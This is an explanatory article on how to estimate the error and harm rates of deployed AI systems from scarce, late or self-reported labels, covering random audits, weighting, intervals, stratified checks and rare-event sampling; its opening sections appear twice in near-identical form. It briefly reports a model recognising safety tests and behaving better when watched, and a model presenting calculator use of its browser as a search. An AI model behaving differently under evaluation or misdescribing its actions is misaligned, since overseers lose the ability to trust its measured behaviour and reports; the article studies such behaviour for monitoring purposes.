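# Estimating the Error Rates of Deployed AI Systems from Sparse, Delayed and Self-Reported Labels

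## What is a deployed error rate, and why are its labels scarce, late or biased?

The deployed error rate of an AI system is the share of its outputs that are wrong once people have started using it. A company that runs a chatbot, a bank that scores borrowers with a model, and a hospital that monitors patients through wearable sensors would all like to know this number, but it is hard to get because nobody checks most of the outputs. The checks that do happen are expensive, come months after the event, or come from users and developers who choose what to report. Many of the methods for handling this problem come from survey researchers, epidemiologists and credit analysts, who faced versions of it long before chatbots existed.

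An error rate is the share of a system's outputs, in a specified population and period, that are wrong by a specified standard. A harm rate is the share of uses, users or hours of operation for which the system causes a specified harm. The two rates can differ a lot because some errors cause no harm, such as a wrong dose that a nurse corrects, while accurate answers can cause harm, such as one explaining how to defeat a lock. Both rates are estimated from labels, which are records of whether a particular output was wrong or harmful.

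In a hypothetical case, an assistant handles 1,000,000 conversations a month, and 20,000 of them (2%) contain a serious error. The operator does not know that figure. It has the transcripts and can pay people to read some of them, but it has to estimate how many of the rest contain serious errors.

### What the rate is a share of

The 2% is a rate per conversation, and the same errors give different rates per answer and per user. If the average conversation contains five answers and each bad conversation contains one bad answer, 0.4% of answers are wrong. Suppose also that 200,000 people had five conversations each that month, so 20,000 conversations were bad. The share of users who had a bad conversation is 10% if the errors were spread across 20,000 people, but 2% if 4,000 people had five bad conversations each.

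Published figures show gaps of this size. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.07% of users active in a given week, and 0.01% of messages, show possible signs of psychosis or mania. These rates measure distress among users rather than mistakes by the model, but the arithmetic is the same. Gizmodo converted the percentages into counts of about 560,000 people a week and 1.8 million of roughly 18 billion messages. The per-user rate is seven times the per-message rate because an average user sends about 22 messages a week, while an affected user sends only about three that show such signs.

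The numerator can also differ. For suicide, OpenAI reported 0.15% of weekly users and 0.05% of messages. The user figure covers only explicit indicators of planning or intent, while the message figure also includes implicit indicators of suicidal thoughts, so neither can be converted into the other by division.

For a driverless car, distance is usually a better denominator than the number of trips, since trips vary so much in length. Ten crashes in 5 million miles is a rate of 2 per million miles. If the average trip is five miles, the same ten crashes are a rate of 10 per million trips, which sounds five times worse.

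A deployed error rate depends just as much on the population and period it covers. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues) reports rates of misbehaviour in ChatGPT per 100,000 turns, where a turn is one reply by the model. The rates cover only users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models, and exclude temporary chats, business accounts, traffic from outside software and any conversation with a file attached. The same rates may therefore not hold for a business customer's staff. The rates also changed over time, often more within the life of a single model than from one model to the next, though OpenAI was adjusting the product's instructions during that period.

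A deployed system's measured error rate also depends on the standard used to label its outputs. *Retrieval-Augmented Guardrails for AI-Drafted Patient-Portal Messages* (2025) compares three sets of verdicts on the same 100 AI-drafted replies to patients. Physicians found at least one error in 57 of the replies, while two versions of an automatic judge (a model that labels outputs) found errors in 43 and 36. The physicians objected more often to the clinical reasoning and less often to the style than the judge did.

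### Why a test score is not this rate

A system's failure rate in pre-release tests may not predict its failure rate in use. Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, a report for the US standards institute NIST, warn that most such tests run in controlled settings that cannot account for real-world dynamics. Williams and colleagues add that a test suite may miss whole kinds of use, and that developers often pick prompts because they are likely to cause failures. They also note that models can recognise tests. In 26.8% of runs in one group of safety tests, GPT-5.2 wrote in its reasoning that it was being evaluated, compared with 0.018% of real conversations.

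These distortions can bias the measured error rate in either direction. Hard prompts make the system look worse than it is in ordinary use, while a model that behaves better when it recognises a test will look better. OpenAI reported that a new version of GPT-5 complied with its guidelines in 92% of more than 1,000 difficult mental-health conversations. It warned that error rates on these tests "are not representative of average production traffic", so the other 8% does not estimate how often such conversations go wrong in practice.

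A test can come much closer by imitating real use. Williams and colleagues took real conversations with an older model, removed its last reply, had the new model write a replacement, and counted the misbehaviour. According to OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), the median forecast was off by a factor of 1.5. That is good, but the tail is bad. One behaviour, in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while presenting this as a search, had a forecast rate of 1.7 per 100,000 turns and turned out to occur at 35.2. (An automatic grader produced both numbers, so they share whatever errors it makes.)

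Even an accurate forecast of a system's error rate can become outdated. Dolin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health*, distinguish three kinds of change after release. In covariate shift, the inputs change, as when a clinic starts to see older patients. In label shift, the outcomes become more or less common, as flu does with the seasons. In concept drift, the link between inputs and correct answers changes, for instance because of a new medical guideline. Any of these can change the error rate even if the software stays the same.

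### Four problems with labels

The operator therefore has to measure the rate in use, and for that it needs labels.

Good labels are expensive. In *Case-Specific Rubrics for Clinical AI Evaluation* (2026), 20 clinicians spent 919 hours writing guides for grading clinical AI, at about 18 minutes and $29.50 per accepted guide. Carefully judging a medical conversation could easily take as long as writing one of these guides. At that pace, judging all 1,000,000 of the assistant's conversations would take 300,000 hours and cost around $30 million a month, so the operator can afford to label only a sample. Experts also disagree about labels. When psychiatrists and psychologists reviewed more than 1,800 model responses for OpenAI, they agreed with one another between 71% and 77% of the time.

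Labels can also be late. At the Danish lender Nykredit, a borrower counts as a default if, within 12 months of being scored, they meet any of several criteria, such as falling more than 90 days behind on a payment (Brunholm, Højgaard and colleagues, 2026, *A Functional Representation of Credit Behavior for Probability of Default Modeling*). A default can show up early in the year, but the lender cannot record a "no default" until the whole year has passed. Halfway through the year, every settled label is a default, so counting only the settled labels would give a default rate of 100%. *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (2026) puts the usual delay at 12 to 36 months for credit scoring and 30 to 180 days for fraud.

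Some labels never arrive. If a chatbot confidently gives a false answer and the user believes it and leaves, no trace of the error remains. In *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions*, Potts and Sudhof (2026) used an AI model to label 100,000 real ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024. The model found failures in 62,557 of them. In 79% of those, the user gave no overt sign of a problem; in 12%, the failure was visible; and the rest were mixed. If the same proportions held for the invented assistant, about 2,400 of its 20,000 errors would be clearly visible.

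The 79% needs some care because in most of these conversations the user wrote only one message, and so had no later message in which to object. Among longer conversations the invisible share was 50%. Potts and Sudhof also had newer models answer 2,000 of the old prompts. The failure rate fell from 41.7% to under 10%, and most failures were still invisible. I put little weight on the finding about invisibility, since no user saw the new answers.

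## What is a deployed error rate, and why are its labels scarce, late or biased?

The deployed error rate of an AI system is the share of its outputs that are wrong once people have started using it. Companies that run chatbots, banks that score borrowers with models, and hospitals that monitor patients through wearable sensors would all like to know this number. It is hard to get because nobody checks most of the outputs. The checks that do happen are expensive, come months after the event, or come from users and developers who choose what to report. Survey researchers, epidemiologists and credit analysts faced versions of this problem long before chatbots existed, and many of the methods for handling it come from them.

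An error rate is the share of a system's outputs, in a specified population and period, that are wrong by a specified standard. A harm rate is the share of uses, users or hours of operation in which the system causes a specified harm. The two rates can differ a lot. For example, a nurse may notice and correct a wrong dose before it causes harm, while an accurate answer about how to defeat a lock can be harmful. Estimating either rate requires labels, which are records of whether a particular output was wrong or harmful.

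In an invented example, an assistant handles 1,000,000 conversations a month, and 20,000 of them (2%) contain a serious error. The operator does not know this error rate. It can pay people to read some of the transcripts, but it has to estimate how many of the rest contain serious errors.

### What the rate is a share of

The 2% is a rate per conversation. If the average conversation contains five answers and each bad conversation contains one bad answer, 0.4% of answers are wrong. The share of users affected depends on how the errors are distributed. Suppose 200,000 people have five conversations each in a month, so 20,000 of the million conversations contain a bad answer. If those 20,000 conversations were with different people, 10% of users got a bad answer that month. If 4,000 people had five of them each, 2% did.

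Published figures show gaps of this size. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated that 0.07% of weekly active users and 0.01% of messages show possible signs of psychosis or mania. These rates measure distress among users rather than mistakes by the model, but the arithmetic is the same. The news site Gizmodo converted them to about 560,000 people and 1.8 million of roughly 18 billion messages a week. The per-user rate is seven times the per-message rate because an average user sends some 22 messages a week, while an affected user sends only about three that show such signs.

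The numerator can also differ. OpenAI reported signs of suicidal thinking or planning in 0.15% of weekly users and 0.05% of messages. The user figure counts only explicit indicators of planning or intent, while the message figure also counts implicit indicators of suicidal thoughts, so one can't be converted into the other by division.

For a driverless car, distance is usually a better denominator than trips, because trips vary so much in length. Ten crashes in 5 million miles is a rate of 2 per million miles. If the average trip is five miles, the same ten crashes are a rate of 10 per million trips, which sounds five times worse.

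An error rate depends just as much on the users and the period it covers. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues) gives rates of misbehaviour in ChatGPT per 100,000 turns, where a turn is one reply by the model. The rates cover only users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models, and they exclude temporary chats, enterprise accounts and any conversation with a file attached, so they may not hold for a business customer's staff. The rates also changed over time, often by more within the life of a single model than from one model to the next, though OpenAI was adjusting the product's instructions during that period.

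An error rate also depends on who labels the outputs and what standard they apply. In *Retrieval-Augmented Guardrails for AI-Drafted Patient-Portal Messages* (2025), physicians and two versions of an automatic judge (a model that labels outputs) reviewed the same 100 AI-drafted replies to patients. The physicians found at least one error in 57 replies, while one judge found errors in 43 and the other in 36. The physicians objected more often to the clinical reasoning and less often to the style than the judges did.

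### Why a test score is not this rate

A system's failure rate in pre-release tests may not predict its failure rate in deployment. Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, a report for the US standards institute NIST, warn that most such tests run in controlled settings that cannot account for real-world dynamics. Williams and colleagues add that a test suite may miss whole kinds of use, that test designers often pick prompts because they are likely to cause failures, and that models can recognise tests. In 26.8% of runs in one group of safety tests, GPT-5.2 wrote in its reasoning that it was being evaluated, compared with 0.018% of real conversations.

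These distortions can make the measured error rate too high or too low. Hard prompts make a system look worse than it is in ordinary use, while a model that behaves better when it recognises a test looks better than it is. OpenAI reported that a new version of GPT-5 complied with its guidelines in 92% of more than 1,000 difficult mental-health conversations. The other 8% is not an estimate of how often such conversations go wrong in practice, and OpenAI warned that error rates on these tests "are not representative of average production traffic".

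A test can come much closer by imitating real use. Williams and colleagues took real conversations with an older model, removed its last reply, had the new model write a replacement, and counted the misbehaviour. According to OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), the median forecast was off by a factor of 1.5. Some were much further off. One behaviour, in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while presenting this as a search, had a forecast rate of 1.7 per 100,000 turns and turned out to occur at 35.2. (An automatic grader produced both numbers, so they share whatever errors it makes.)

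Even an accurate forecast of the error rate can become outdated. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (Dolin, Li and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes three kinds of change after release. In covariate shift, the inputs change, as when a clinic starts to see older patients. In label shift, the outcomes become more or less common, as flu does with the seasons. In concept drift, the link between inputs and correct answers changes, for instance because of a new medical guideline. Any of these can change the error rate even if the software stays the same.

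### Four problems with labels

The operator therefore has to measure the rate in use, and for that it needs labels.

Good labels are expensive. For *Case-Specific Rubrics for Clinical AI Evaluation* (2026), 20 clinicians spent 919 hours writing guides for grading clinical AI, at about 18 minutes and $29.50 per accepted guide. Judging a medical conversation carefully could easily take as long as writing a guide. At that pace, judging all 1,000,000 of the assistant's conversations would take 300,000 hours and cost around $30 million a month, so the operator can only afford to label a sample. Even expensive labels are uncertain. When psychiatrists and psychologists reviewed more than 1,800 model responses for OpenAI, they agreed with one another 71% to 77% of the time.

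Labels can also be late. In *A Functional Representation of Credit Behavior for Probability of Default Modeling*, Brunholm, Højgaard and colleagues (2026) report that the Danish lender Nykredit counts a borrower as a default if, within 12 months of the scoring date, they meet any of several criteria, such as falling more than 90 days behind on a payment. The lender can record a default as soon as one occurs, but it must wait the full 12 months to record a "no default". Six months after scoring a group of borrowers, it has settled labels only for those who defaulted, so a default rate calculated from settled labels alone would be 100%. *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (2026) gives label delays of 12 to 36 months for credit scoring and 30 to 180 days for fraud.

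Some labels never arrive. A user may believe a chatbot's confident but false answer and leave, so nobody records an error. In *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions*, Potts and Sudhof (2026) used an AI model to label 100,000 real ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024, and it found failures in 62,557. The user gave no overt sign of a problem in 79% of those, the failure was visible in 12%, and the rest were mixed. If the same held for the invented assistant, about 2,400 of its 20,000 errors would be clearly visible.

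The 79% is hard to interpret because in 63% of the sampled conversations the user wrote only one message, so they had no later chance to object. Among longer conversations the invisible share was 50%. Potts and Sudhof also had newer models answer 2,000 of the old prompts. The failure rate fell from 41.7% to under 10%, and most of the remaining failures still counted as invisible. This is weak evidence about today's users because none of them saw the new answers.

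The remaining problem is that many labels are self-reports. Users give a thumbs-down only if they notice the error and bother to click, and patients record a seizure in a diary only if they know it happened. One participant in the workshops behind Rao and colleagues' report expected people to ignore pop-up surveys or answer them only when unhappy. Phone prompts, which researchers use to confirm events such as meals, help when people forget to report. But Oloko-Oba, Esenogho and Aruleba (2026) point out in *From Biosignals to Bedside* that people still answer late or not at all, and that whether they answer depends on what they are doing.

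### Self-reports by users, developers and models

Users and patients are the most familiar source of self-reports. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025) reports both survey answers and expert labels from a trial of an AI tool across 39,849 patient visits. All the clinicians who had the tool and answered the survey said it helped them improve care, and 75% called the effect substantial. Physicians who rated the visits found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors in the group with the tool. GPT-4.1, used as an automatic grader, estimated a 22% reduction in treatment errors. The clinicians were right that the tool helped, but no one could have estimated the reduction in errors from their answers.

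Developers also report on their own systems. For the ChatGPT figures above, OpenAI defined the categories, ran the graders and decided what to publish. That does not make the figures wrong, and few outsiders could have produced them. But participants in the NIST workshops complained of a lack of incentives to report incidents. Many developers may also have little to report. Dolin and colleagues cite a review in which only 9% of the AI health tools registered with the US Food and Drug Administration had a plan for surveillance after release.

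Lastly, a model can report on itself by stating its confidence in an answer. This is useful if the model is well calibrated, meaning that answers given with 90% confidence are right 90% of the time, but often it is not. In *OWE-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of long engineering tasks, fourteen models forecast how each of their runs would score on hidden test cases. All fourteen were too optimistic, by 21 points on average. The ranges they gave as 80% likely to contain the score did so in only 55% of runs. An operator could correct for overconfidence of a known size, but would need labels to measure it.

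### Sampling error and bias

Suppose the assistant's operator pays for a random audit. It draws 1,000 conversations at random and obtains a reference label for each, that is, the best verdict available. The experts find 20 errors, so the estimate is 2%. Another draw might have given 14 errors, or 27. This is sampling error, and a confidence interval expresses its likely size. For a proportion p in a sample of n, the usual approximate 95% interval is p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n), which here runs from about 1.1% to 2.9%. If the operator repeated the whole audit many times, about 95% of such intervals would contain the true rate. Four times as many labels would halve the width. (The approximation is poor when the sample holds only a handful of errors.)

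Collecting more data of the same kind does not reduce bias. Suppose the operator skips the audit and counts complaints instead. Users report 5% of the serious errors, a share known as the reporting rate, and for simplicity they never complain without cause. The operator then receives 1,000 complaints and calculates an apparent error rate of 0.1%. The same formula gives a narrow interval, from 0.094% to 0.106%, but the true rate is 20 times the estimate.

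Statisticians distinguish two sources of such bias. Selection bias arises when the labelled cases differ from the unlabelled ones, as they do here. Response bias arises when people report inaccurately, for example when a user marks a correct answer as wrong because they disliked it.

### Sensitivity, specificity and precision

An automatic judge can label all 1,000,000 conversations, but it makes mistakes. Its sensitivity, or recall, is the share of true errors it flags, and its specificity is the share of error-free conversations it leaves unflagged. With a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 95%, it would flag 18,000 of the 20,000 bad conversations and 49,000 of the 980,000 good ones. Those 67,000 flags give an apparent error rate of 6.7%, when the true rate is 2%. Precision, the share of flagged cases that are true errors, is 27%.

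The judge's precision is low because errors are rare, and it falls further as they become rarer. If the assistant improved until 1% of conversations contained an error, the same judge's precision would drop to 15%. OpenAI gives the example of a disease that affects one person in 10,000, for which even a highly accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones. Prati and de Faria (2026), in *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels*, therefore recommend tracking recall and specificity, which don't necessarily change when errors become more or less common. Accuracy is also a poor measure here, because a judge that never flagged anything would be correct on 98% of the assistant's conversations.

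### Why a label is missing

Whether the available labels can stand in for the rest depends on why the others are missing. Statisticians distinguish three patterns.

- Missing completely at random: the reason has nothing to do with the case. A disk failure wipes out a random tenth of the experts' verdicts.
- Missing at random: the reason depends only on things the operator can observe. Reviewers read a larger share of long conversations than of short ones, but pick at random within each group.
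- Missing not at random: whether the label is missing depends on what it would have said, even after allowing for everything else observed. Users who believe a false answer do not report it.

The disk failure makes the estimate somewhat less precise but doesn't bias it. The reviewers' preference for long conversations biases a raw count, but the operator can correct for it. Suppose 100,000 of the conversations are long, with errors in 11%, and 900,000 are short, with errors in 1%. Reviewers read 1,000 of each and find errors in 110 long conversations and 10 short ones, or 6% of what they read. Weighting each group's error rate by its share of the traffic gives 0.1 × 11% + 0.9 × 1% = 2%, which is the correct rate.

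Weighting the complaints cannot correct for users who believed a false answer, because those users don't complain. The operator can weight by length, topic, language or anything else in its logs, and these silent errors will still be missing from every group. To estimate how many there are, the operator needs labels collected in some other way, or an assumption about how often users stay silent.

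## How many randomly checked cases does an estimate need?

A random audit gives the operator labels that do not depend on anyone noticing or reporting an error. The number of conversations the operator must check depends mostly on how rare the errors are. At an error rate of 2%, 1,000 checks give a usable estimate. If a harm occurs once in 10,000 conversations, 1,000 checks have a 90% chance of finding no cases.

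### Why random selection removes selection bias

Complaints undercount errors because users can only report the mistakes they notice. In a random audit, the operator gives every conversation the same chance of being checked. If that chance is 1 in 1,000, the sample includes, on average, 1 in 1,000 of the errors that users noticed and the same fraction of those they missed, including kinds of errors that nobody has thought of yet. The sample's error rate therefore equals the true rate on average.

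The chances can differ between conversations as long as the operator knows them. Let π_i be the probability that conversation i enters the sample, and let y_i be 1 if the conversation contains an error and 0 if it does not. The Horvitz–Thompson estimator, which dates from 1952, divides each sampled label by its probability of selection:

estimated error rate = (1/N) × Σ y_i/π_i

Here N is the number of conversations in the population, and the sum runs over the sampled ones. A bad conversation i enters the sample with probability π_i. It adds 1/π_i to the sum if it is sampled and nothing if it isn't, so its average contribution is π_i × 1/π_i = 1, which is what it adds to the true count of errors.

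This argument assumes nothing about which conversations are bad, but it requires that every conversation has some chance of selection and that the operator knows that chance. OpenAI leaves some traffic, such as temporary chats, out of its ChatGPT samples. Those conversations have no chance of selection, and weighting can't correct for their absence. Complaints fail the second condition because nobody knows how likely a given user is to complain. Surveys of volunteers have the same problem, so they have to estimate their weights. An audit can also lose its guarantee after the sample is drawn, for example if reviewers skip conversations that are very long or in a language they don't read.

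### An interval for a small number of errors

For the audit that found 20 errors in 1,000 conversations, the standard error is √(0.02 × 0.98/1,000), or 0.44 percentage points. The total number of conversations hardly affects this figure. Even if the assistant handled 100 million conversations a month, 1,000 checks would be almost exactly as precise.

The usual approximate interval, here 1.1% to 2.9%, works badly when the checks find few errors. Two errors in 1,000 checks would give an interval from −0.08% to 0.48%, and no errors would give an interval of zero width, which wrongly implies that the assistant's error rate is known to be exactly zero.

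The Wilson interval avoids both problems. It contains every rate p that lies within 1.96 standard errors of the observed share p̂, but it calculates the standard error from p instead of p̂. Solving for p, with z = 1.96, gives these limits:

[p̂ + z²/2n ± z√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

The interval is 1.3% to 3.1% for 20 errors in 1,000 cases, and 0.05% to 0.73% for two errors in 1,000. The "exact" or Clopper–Pearson interval is an alternative that uses the binomial distribution directly and covers the true rate at least 95% of the time. It is usually a little wider (1.2% to 3.1% for the 20 errors), but either interval is fine for an audit.

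### The rule of three

If the operator finds no failures in n independent random checks, the 95% upper limit on the true failure rate is about 3/n. If the true rate is p, the chance that all n checks come back clean is (1 − p)^n. The upper limit is the rate at which this chance falls to 5%, because any higher rate would have produced at least one failure more than 95% of the time. Taking logarithms of (1 − p)^n = 0.05 gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n.

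After 1,000 clean checks, the limit is 0.3%, which still allows up to 3,000 harmful conversations a month. Ruling out a harm rate above 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 clean checks. At the 18 minutes and $29.50 per case assumed earlier, those checks would take 9,000 hours and cost $885,000. If the reviewers find one harmful conversation in n checks, the limit rises to about 4.7/n, and the operator needs about 47,000 checks to rule out the same rate. If the reviewers miss half of the harmful conversations they check, the limit after n clean checks doubles to 6/n.

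Automatic graders make much larger samples practical. Williams and colleagues drew user turns uniformly at random from ChatGPT traffic and analysed about 1.3 million conversations across four model releases. They predicted that no new kind of misaligned behaviour would appear in at least 0.003% of traffic, which they took as the smallest rate they could detect. By the rule of three, 100,000 checks that found no cases would rule out a rate above that. To compare rates by ratio, they needed a non-zero number for behaviours with no cases, so they used (K + ½)/(N + 1), where K is the number of cases and N the number of turns. With no cases in 100,000 turns, this gives a reasonable point estimate of 0.5 per 100,000, but the upper limit from the rule of three is 3 per 100,000, six times as high.

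### Spending more checks where errors are likely

Most of the 1,000 checks go to conversations without errors. The operator can use the checks better if it has a quick way to flag likely errors, such as a keyword filter or an automatic judge. Suppose the flag marks 5% of the assistant's conversations and catches 80% of the errors. Then 16,000 of the 50,000 flagged conversations contain errors (32%), as do 4,000 of the 950,000 unflagged ones (0.42%).

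In stratified sampling, the operator draws cases separately from each group, or stratum, and weights the results by the groups' sizes. The best way to divide a fixed number of checks is Neyman allocation, which gives each stratum a number proportional to N_h × √(p_h(1 − p_h)), where N_h is the stratum's size and p_h its error rate. Larger strata get more checks, and so do strata where the outcome of a check is harder to predict. Here, the operator would check about 275 flagged and 725 unflagged conversations.

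On average, the reviewers would find 88 errors among the 275 flagged conversations and three among the 725 unflagged ones. The raw error rate of 9.1% is far too high because flagged conversations are overrepresented in the sample. Horvitz–Thompson weighting corrects this by counting each flagged check as 50,000/275 ≈ 182 conversations and each unflagged check as 950,000/725 ≈ 1,310. The estimated number of errors is then 88 × 182 + 3 × 1,310, or just under 20,000. The table compares this split with others.

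| Flagged / unflagged checks | Standard error (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| No strata, 1,000 at random | 0.44 |
| 50 / 950 (in proportion to size) | 0.39 |
| 275 / 725 (Neyman) | 0.27 |
| 500 / 500 | 0.29 |
| 900 / 100 | 0.62 |

With the Neyman split, 1,000 checks give as precise an estimate as about 2,700 checks without strata. To set the split, the operator has to guess the strata's error rates from a pilot or last month's audit. The guess can be rough, since even an equal split does nearly as well. Putting 900 of the checks on flagged conversations is worse than ignoring the flag, because the remaining 100 are too few to estimate the error rate precisely in the other 95% of the traffic.

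Checking only flagged conversations would be worse still. Unflagged conversations would never be checked, so the estimate would be 1.6% however many checks the operator made. The operator also couldn't learn that the flag catches 80% of errors, because that figure depends on how many errors the flag misses. If an update to the assistant introduced a new kind of error that the flag doesn't detect, the audit would show no change.

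Even in the good design, most of the uncertainty comes from the unflagged stratum. If 725 checks find three errors, an exact interval for the number of errors among the unflagged conversations runs from roughly 800 to 11,400. The 0.27 points fairly summarizes the design's average precision, but a symmetric interval built from it would be misleading in any one month.

Lin, Krever and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Mislabels Are Equal*, tested a version of this design that updates the allocation after every check. Their main dataset holds 33,403 species labels from wildlife sensors in Kenya. They grouped the records by submitted label and camera station, predicted each group's error rate from the checks so far, and allocated most of the next checks by Neyman's rule. They allocated the rest by the number of unchecked records in each group, so that a group with a predicted error rate of zero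 still got some checks. They needed a median of 603 expert checks to estimate the share of wrong labels to within 2 percentage points, compared with 814 when they drew records uniformly and used the same kind of interval. On a text dataset, the number fell only from 293 to 281. The method helps when errors cluster in groups that the auditor can identify in advance.

The Kenyan case also shows why an operator might count some errors more heavily than others. Payments to landowners can depend on a biodiversity score, and the submitted labels implied a score of 8.16, which the experts' corrections lowered to 4.94. Labelling a cow as a lion changes the score much more than confusing two common species, because it adds a rare species. The Horvitz–Thompson formula works for any number y_i, so the operator of a chatbot could replace the 0 or 1 with an estimate of the harm each error causes.

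### Many conversations from one user

The standard errors above assume that the checks are independent. Conversations from the same user often aren't, since someone who asks about the same medicine every day may get the same wrong answer every day. Suppose the operator draws 200 users and reads five conversations from each. If each user contributes m conversations, and ρ is the correlation between the labels of two conversations from the same user, n checks are worth only

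n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With ρ = 0.1, the 1,000 checks are worth 714. In the extreme case described earlier, in which 4,000 users had five bad conversations each and everyone else had none, ρ is 1. The 1,000 checks are then worth 200, and the standard error is 0.99 points instead of 0.44. Clean checks lose value in the same way. At ρ = 1, 30,000 clean checks on 6,000 users would only rule out a rate above 1 in 2,000.

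Drawing conversations at random from the whole million largely avoids this, because a sample of 1,000 would contain only about two pairs from the same user. The operator could also draw users first and then one conversation from each. Each of a heavy user's conversations is then less likely to be selected, so the operator needs to weight each sampled conversation by the number of conversations its user had.

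### Following a rate that changes

The error rate may change from month to month while the label budget stays the same. With 1,000 checks a month, or about 33 a day, a 2% error rate produces on average two errors every three days, so daily estimates are mostly noise. Pooling checks over a longer period reduces the noise, but the operator then discovers changes later. An operator who compares whole months would probably notice a rise from 2% to 4% but miss a rise to 2.5%. Detecting the smaller rise 80% of the time would take about 14,000 checks a month.

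Dolin and colleagues propose a hypothesis test with a tolerance. The monitor raises an alarm only if the evidence shows that performance has fallen by more than some amount τ, which the operator chooses based on what would matter in practice. A smaller τ requires more labels.

*MLDemon* (Ginart, Zhang and Zou, 2022) describes an early method for allocating a label budget over time. The method combines unlabelled data with a small number of expert labels and decides when to request another label. It outperformed earlier approaches on datasets that changed over time. Ginart and colleagues also proved that, for a broad class of changes, no method can do better in the worst case by more than a constant factor. However, unlabelled data can't reveal concept drift that leaves the inputs unchanged, so an operator should keep checking some random cases even when the traffic looks stable.

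Some newer methods use labels to make a decision instead of estimating a rate. *When Should We Intervene at Test Time?* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses a few labels on each batch of images to choose between versions of a classifier, and directs them to the comparisons that could still change the choice. Directing labels this way is efficient, but the raw share of errors among them would not estimate the error rate. The paper also shows that if the labelling is biased enough to favour the worse version, collecting more labels makes the wrong choice more certain.

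Anyone tracking a rate will also check the results more than once, but an ordinary 95% interval is valid only for a single look at a sample size fixed in advance. *Optimal Labelling Designs for Sequential Decisions on Language Model Updates* (2026) warns that repeating an ordinary test as labels arrive, and stopping at the first alarm, raises the false alarm rate. With ten evenly spaced looks, a test designed to raise a false alarm 5% of the time does so about 19% of the time.

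A confidence sequence solves this problem. It is a series of intervals, one after each check, with at least a 95% probability that every interval contains the true value. The operator can therefore look at the interval after each check and stop once it is narrow enough.

Lin and colleagues build their interval from imaginary bets. For each candidate rate m, a gambler starts with $1 and bets that the true rate is higher than m. After each check, the gambler's money is multiplied by 1 + λ(Z − m), where Z is an unbiased estimate of the rate based on that check and λ is a stake chosen beforehand. If the true rate is m, the bets are fair and the gambler's expected wealth stays at $1. By Ville's inequality, the chance of ever reaching $40 is then at most 1 in 40. A second gambler bets that the rate is lower than m. The interval contains every m against which neither gambler has reached $40, so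 the chance that it ever excludes the true rate is at most 2 in 40, or 5%.

This protection requires more labels. On the text dataset, Lin and colleagues needed a median of 281 checks with their confidence sequence. An ordinary interval, looked at only once, would have needed 119, although that figure relies on an approximation and on knowing the true variance. On the Kenyan data, their confidence sequence needed 603 checks, while an older one from 2020 needed 4,021.

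*Designing Service Systems from Textual Evidence* (2026) shows that such intervals remain valid when past results and an automatic judge's scores determine which cases go to a human. *Optimal Labelling Designs* lists other methods from 2025 and 2026, including one that tests whether a model update has made results worse by more than a tolerance. A confidence sequence for a fixed dataset does not by itself track an error rate that changes over time. The operator could use Lin and colleagues' method to audit a finished month and stop checking early, but it would need new checks to estimate next month's rate.

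### Failures too rare to sample

Random sampling becomes impractical for very rare failures. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) estimate in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* that measuring a probability of about 1 in 100,000 takes around a million samples. That would yield about ten occurrences and a standard error of roughly a third of the estimate. OpenAI does not expect its replay method to measure behaviours rarer than 1 in 200,000 messages. A failure that occurs once in ten million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing in a random sample of a million.

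Larger samples also don't correct for differences between the simulation and real use. OpenAI's forecast of how often a model would use its browser as a calculator was far too low, mainly because the replay environment did not match the live product.

Importance sampling is one way to study rarer failures. A researcher draws answers from a modified model that fails more often than the real one, and weights each failure by p/q to correct for the higher failure rate. Here p is the real model's probability of giving that answer and q is the modified model's. If the real model gives a certain harmful answer once in 10,000 attempts and the modified model gives it once in 10, each occurrence counts as a thousandth of a failure. Horvitz–Thompson weighting uses the same idea.

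*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) used this approach to match brute-force estimates with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. It could estimate a probability of around 1 in 10,000 from 500 samples. However, each estimate applies to a single prompt, and harmless rewordings could change the probability by several orders of magnitude.

The estimates also depend on an automatic judge. In a separate experiment, Angell and colleagues sampled 10,000 answers to each of 313 harmful requests, and the judge found at least one harmful answer from Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, for 74% of the requests. A judge that wrongly flagged one safe answer in 10,000 would flag at least one answer for about 63% of the requests even if every answer were safe. The finding may still be correct, but at rates this low, a very small error rate in the judge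 can greatly change the result.

Importance sampling can also go wrong in a way that resembles neglecting the unflagged stratum. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) describes this problem, which arises when the modified model rarely produces some kind of failure that the real model does produce. Most runs miss that kind of failure altogether, and the occasional run that includes it gives it an enormous weight. The estimate is right on average but varies too much between runs to be useful.

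Liu and colleagues use the real model instead of a modified one. They generate many answers in parallel, pause at intervals, and copy the partial answers that seem likely to end in failure while dropping some of the others. They adjust the weight given to each answer to keep the estimate unbiased. For one story prompt with a failure probability of about 1.24 in 100,000, their best version averaged 1.29 in 100,000 over 40 runs and was about twice as efficient as direct sampling. But the standard deviation between runs was 2 in 100,000, larger than the probability itself, so a single run would give little information about it.

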